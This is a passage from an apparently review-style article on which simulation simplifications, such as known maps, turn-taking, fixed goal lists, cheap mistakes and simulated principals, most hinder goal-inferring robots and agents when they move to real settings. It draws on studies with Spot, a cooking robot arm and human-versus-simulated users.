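The size of the performance gap is much less certain than these causes. With 66 trials, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, which is larger than the gap. The simulation also used only six large and medium-sized objects as targets, while the real search included small ones, such as a whiteboard marker that Spot never found. With only the large and medium objects, Spot succeeded in 25 of 48 trials, or 52%, which is close to the simulated rate.

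Perception can be the main problem even in a simulator. In the simulated scenes of *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the principal states the task, and the agent sees through the principal's eyes, as if from smart glasses, and tells the principal what to do. Twelve language models that accept images took the agent's role, and the best completed 41.7% of the tasks. Depending on the model, the first mistake in 70% to 86% of failed tasks was that the agent misread the scene or forgot what had happened.

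### Discrete moves

When a principal can only step north, south, east or west, the agent knows exactly which choice they made and which ones they rejected. But a person's arm moves continuously, so a robot has to decide where one action ends and the next begins, such as when the person stops tidying the counter and starts reaching for the salt.

Discrete moves also keep planning manageable because they give the agent a ready-made list of actions to consider, which continuous movement doesn't provide. In Ghose and colleagues' cooking simulation, the agent considers the five most likely actions at each turn and looks four turns ahead, which gives up to 625 possible futures. Looking one more turn ahead would multiply that by five.

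Grid simulations leave out the space a robot like Spot needs to turn round. Spot's navigation software did not plan a route where a half-turn between desks would have left as little as 20 millimetres of clearance, which contributed to some of the timeouts. The TurtleBot 4, a smaller wheeled robot, suited the building's narrow passages better, but carpet and small changes in floor level stopped it.

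Aljalbout and colleagues list many other physical effects that simulators simplify. Real joints bend, friction changes as surfaces slide, and a draining battery reduces the force a motor can produce. An agent trained in a simulator can also learn to rely on the simulator's errors, for example by using a grip that would slip on a real cup.

These problems affect how well a robot can help more than how well it can infer the goal. Designers often separate the two by letting the agent choose a direction or destination while a different controller moves the legs or wheels. Goal inference also doesn't require discrete moves, since the study that inferred destinations from recordings of pedestrians and vehicles worked with continuous paths.

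### Turn-taking

When the principal and the agent take turns, the agent has as long as it needs to think and always sees the result of one action before choosing the next. Ghose and colleagues also assume that a cooking step takes the same amount of time whoever does it.

Suppose a smoothie and a parfait share their first six steps and differ at the seventh. If the principal and the agent alternate, starting with the principal, each does three of the shared steps, and the principal's fourth step reveals which one they want. The agent has halved the number of shared steps the principal must do. But if the agent is a robot arm that takes four times as long per step as a person, the shared steps take as long as 3 + 3 × 4 = 15 human steps. The principal could have done all six alone in less than half that time.

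If the robot and the principal worked at the same time instead of taking turns, the principal would do five of the shared steps while the robot's slow arm did one. The cooking agent's strategy of doing the shared steps would then let the principal reach the step that reveals the objective only one step sooner.

Turn-taking may also have affected the comparison between methods. Bayesian delegation, which did worst in the cooking simulation, was designed for partners who act at the same time, and Ghose and colleagues had to adapt it to alternating turns. The results therefore don't show which method would work best without turn-taking.

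None of these experiments compares the same agent with and without turn-taking. Chua and colleagues' robot exchanged data with a separate computer over Wi-Fi, which adds a different kind of delay, but they didn't measure its effect.

### Short lists and fixed goals

There is fairly direct evidence that a short list of goals makes the task easier. In the 2025 cooking study that combined actions with language, giving the agent the list of recipes cut its mistakes by more than half. The cooks were simulated, but access to the list plausibly explains most of the improvement.

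The 2026 cooking agent depends even more on its list of recipes. Ghose and colleagues trained a network to recognise goals from 10,000 sequences of actions for each of the 30 recipes. To add a 31st, they would have to generate more sequences and retrain the network. Even for recipes on the list, the network correctly identified only 84% of the sequences held back from training, because so many recipes share steps.

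A designer can sometimes make the assumption true by having the principal choose from a fixed list of goals. A robot that delivers parcels to 20 offices has 20 possible destinations, apart from mistakes and unusual requests, but a household robot's possible goals have no such limit.

Designers have a harder time stopping people from changing their minds. Someone who runs out of yogurt may switch from a parfait to oatmeal, and the agent's evidence for parfait then counts against the new goal. The earlier robot demonstration, in which the recipe changed, shows that an agent can be slow to notice. How much this matters overall depends on how often people change goals, which researchers can't learn by assigning goals to participants.

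### Mistakes that cost almost nothing

In the cooking simulation, a wrong action mostly wastes a turn, but if a real robot pours tomato into the wrong pan, the principal may have to start again.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure where the tomato should go. In the simulation, a correct pour saves one step and a wrong one wastes one, so pouring saves 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 steps on average. In a real kitchen, a wrong pour could ruin the meal. If that wastes 18.7 steps, the length of an average meal, pouring loses about one step on average, because 0.9 − 0.1 × 18.7 = −0.97. The agent should then wait and ask a question unless it is about 95% sure.

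The *ColorGrid* experiments showed that the relative size of a penalty can determine whether an agent collects everything or nothing, but they tested this only on a grid, with one trained agent per setting.

Spot's encounters with glass are more realistic, but they were rare. When Chua and colleagues excluded the two emergency stops and the five trials that ended in a forbidden area, Spot's success rate rose from 45.5% to 50.8%. The higher figure roughly measures whether the robot could find the object, ignoring what it might walk into on the way.

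### Do simulated principals behave like people?

Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated people usually follow set patterns of movement and react to a robot only in basic ways. A robot trained with them can learn to exploit this. For example, *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*, a survey by Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), includes a pedestrian model that assumes everyone avoids collisions in the same way. A robot trained among such pedestrians might learn to expect that people will always step aside as much as it does.

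Kabir and Mysorewala compared more than 100 works on robots that learn to move politely among people. They report that results remain hard to transfer from simulation to hardware, and that there is no standard way to measure social behaviour. A robot that reaches its destination without touching anyone may still have made people uncomfortable. If studies measure comfort differently, or not at all, we can't tell from them how much comfort is lost between simulation and hardware.

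Researchers have tested simulated people more directly outside robot navigation, with conflicting results.

**Simulated customers made the task easier.** In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a software agent helped 451 people who played customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, such as booking a flight. The same agent also served customers played by 31 language models. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

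Most of the general-purpose language models made the agent look better than people did. They tended to be more polite, give more information at once and complain less when something went wrong. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Four models trained to imitate people made the agent look worse, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions. They also tried to make another simulator more realistic by describing these differences in its prompt. Some of its habits became more human, but it resembled people less overall.

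In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), agents trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings, even though the human ratings were inconsistent. The agents learned to control a simulated arm and a simulated one-legged hopper. Eight people rated short clips of the movements, and the method inferred a reward function from 100 ratings at a time. Some people used four rating levels and others as many as 12, and they often gave different ratings to movements with similar true scores.

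The method uses the order of the ratings, not their size. Kharyal and colleagues' analysis suggests that it can recover the right order despite random errors, as long as better movements still get higher ratings on average. But the researchers told people what to look for, such as slow, controlled movements close to the target. The test therefore shows that the method works when people apply a given standard unevenly, but not what would happen if they had different standards of their own.

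**Simulated and human partners got similar results.** Wang and colleagues replaced the simulated principal in 36 of their tasks with each of three people, who also acted inside the simulator. The table shows how often four agents succeeded with the study's usual simulated principal and with people:

| Agent | Simulated principal | Average with three people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36% | 43% |
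| Muse Spark 1.1 | 25% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19% | 21% |

If anything, the tasks were slightly harder with the simulated principal than with a person. With the best agent, the simulated principal and a person got the same outcome on 84% of tasks on average, and two people did on 85%. At these success rates, outcomes would match by chance on about 52% of tasks.

This is encouraging, but three people are a small sample, and the role left them little to decide. Wang and colleagues instructed the simulated principals to follow the agent's guidance instead of pursuing their own aims, and the paper's conclusion covers only how well the simulation represents people who follow instructions.

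Differences in how much freedom people had may explain much of the conflict. Kharyal and colleagues' raters applied criteria they had been given, and Wang and colleagues' participants carried out guidance. Zhou and colleagues' customers had an assigned task, but they could decide what to mention first, what to leave out and how to react to a mistake. An agent infers a goal from those decisions, so the customer-service study is probably the most relevant warning of the three, although it is the furthest from a robot and its participants only typed.

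Results from navigation tasks also differed between simulated and real people. On the grid with coloured tiles, the pragmatic agent lost its advantage when real teachers replaced simulated ones. In the object-search study, people gave much shorter answers than the simulated principal.

Zhou and colleagues suggest still using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. For a robot, the tasks would also have to include people who move, hesitate and get in the way.

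### A cooking robot that kept the simulation's symbols

Ghose and colleagues tried their cooking method on a physical robot arm with a camera overhead. The set-up kept many of the simulation's advantages. The person said aloud what they were doing, and a program matched the words to one of the simulation's action labels. Each ingredient was in a container of its own colour so the arm could find it. The food was artificial, coloured beads replaced liquids, and the appliances switched on but had no heat or sharp blades.

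One of the researchers cooked two meals with the robot, each time using four methods and starting with the same action. The methods added this many steps:

| Method | Kale and tomato smoothie | Nut and chocolate parfait |
|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points | 1 | 3 |
| Information-gain planning | 7 | 8 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring earlier actions | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian delegation | 10 | 10 |

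The demonstration shows that the system can turn speech into symbols, choose an action from them and have a real arm carry it out. A simulation can't establish this, because a real arm may drop things or a real camera may fail to find them.

The results are much weaker evidence about whether the agent could infer a goal from ordinary cooking. The planner received the same kinds of symbols as in the simulation, so the same method unsurprisingly came out ahead. Because the cook announced each action, the agent did not have to recognise it. The cook also knew how the system worked, which might have made their actions easier to interpret. Ghose and colleagues fairly describe the trials as proof-of-concept case studies.

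A more informative experiment would remove these aids one at a time. The researchers could first have the camera recognise actions without narration, then replace the coloured containers with ordinary packaging, and finally use participants who choose their own meals. The extra steps at each stage would directly measure how much the removed aid had helped.

The group's hide-and-seek demonstration was a harder test of sensing, because the seeker had to recognise the other robot in a camera image and estimate its distance from its apparent size. However, the researchers had mapped the room in advance and divided it into a grid seven to 15 cells wide, and the hider followed a route from the seeker's list.

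### What has worked on real robots

Robots have learned control skills in simulation that worked on real machines. Aljalbout and colleagues cite four-legged robots that cross difficult ground and drones that have beaten human champions in races. The designers specified the objective in both cases, so these successes show that the gap between simulated and real physics can be manageable, but they don't address the gap between simulated and real people.

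In *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025), an agent learns to steer ANYmal, a four-legged robot, towards a goal without hitting anything. A human trainer gives corrections such as "more to the left" instead of demonstrating a route. A neural network learns to predict these corrections, and the agent uses the predictions to explore more efficiently, so the trainer doesn't have to comment on every move.

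In simulation, 350 to 500 corrections were enough to guide the agent, while it took almost ten times as many simple judgements of good or bad. A program supplied the corrections in those comparisons. In the final experiment, people supplied the corrections, and the researchers ran the resulting policy on a real robot.

Their agent avoids two common simplifications. It has no map, only a laser scan of its surroundings, and a separate controller turns its chosen direction into leg movements. But the agent always knows where the goal is. The corrections teach it how to get there, so the result supports using human feedback to train a robot, but not inferring a destination from someone's behaviour.

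Kabir and Mysorewala trace socially aware navigation back to RHINO and MINERVA, which guided visitors around museums in Germany and the United States in the late 1990s. Both robots used maps to track their position. A known map can therefore be a reasonable assumption for a robot that stays in one building, as long as the map includes glass surfaces.

### Which simplifications matter most?

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change one simplification and keep the task the same. Evidence from a real robot is also valuable, but several things usually change at once. On that basis, the simplifications rank roughly as follows:

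| Simplification | Best evidence that it matters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated principal | Results changed when people replaced programs in customer service and on a grid | Two other studies found little difference, and none of the four used a robot |
| Known map and exact positions | Spot missed glass walls and stopped at wrong objects | Camera, building and targets all differed from the simulation |
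| Short list of goals | A cooking agent made fewer than half as many mistakes with the list | The cooks were simulated |
| Nearly free mistakes | Changing the penalties changed what *ColorGrid* agents learned | One trained agent for each setting, on a grid |
| Fixed goal | A robot using an older method was slow to notice a new recipe | It isn't clear how often people change goals |
| Discrete moves | Spot couldn't plan turns in narrow passages | This affected movement, not goal inference |
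| Turn-taking | The arithmetic of a slow robot arm | None of these studies varied it |

The order would depend on the robot. For a museum guide robot with a good map and a few destinations, unpredictable visitors are a bigger problem than an incomplete list of goals. For a kitchen robot, the consequences of mistakes could easily come first.

Turn-taking is last because there is little evidence about it, but it could limit transfer substantially. It would also be one of the easiest simplifications to test. One test would have Ghose and colleagues' simulated cook and agent work at the same time and at different speeds, and would measure how long the meal took instead of how many steps it needed.
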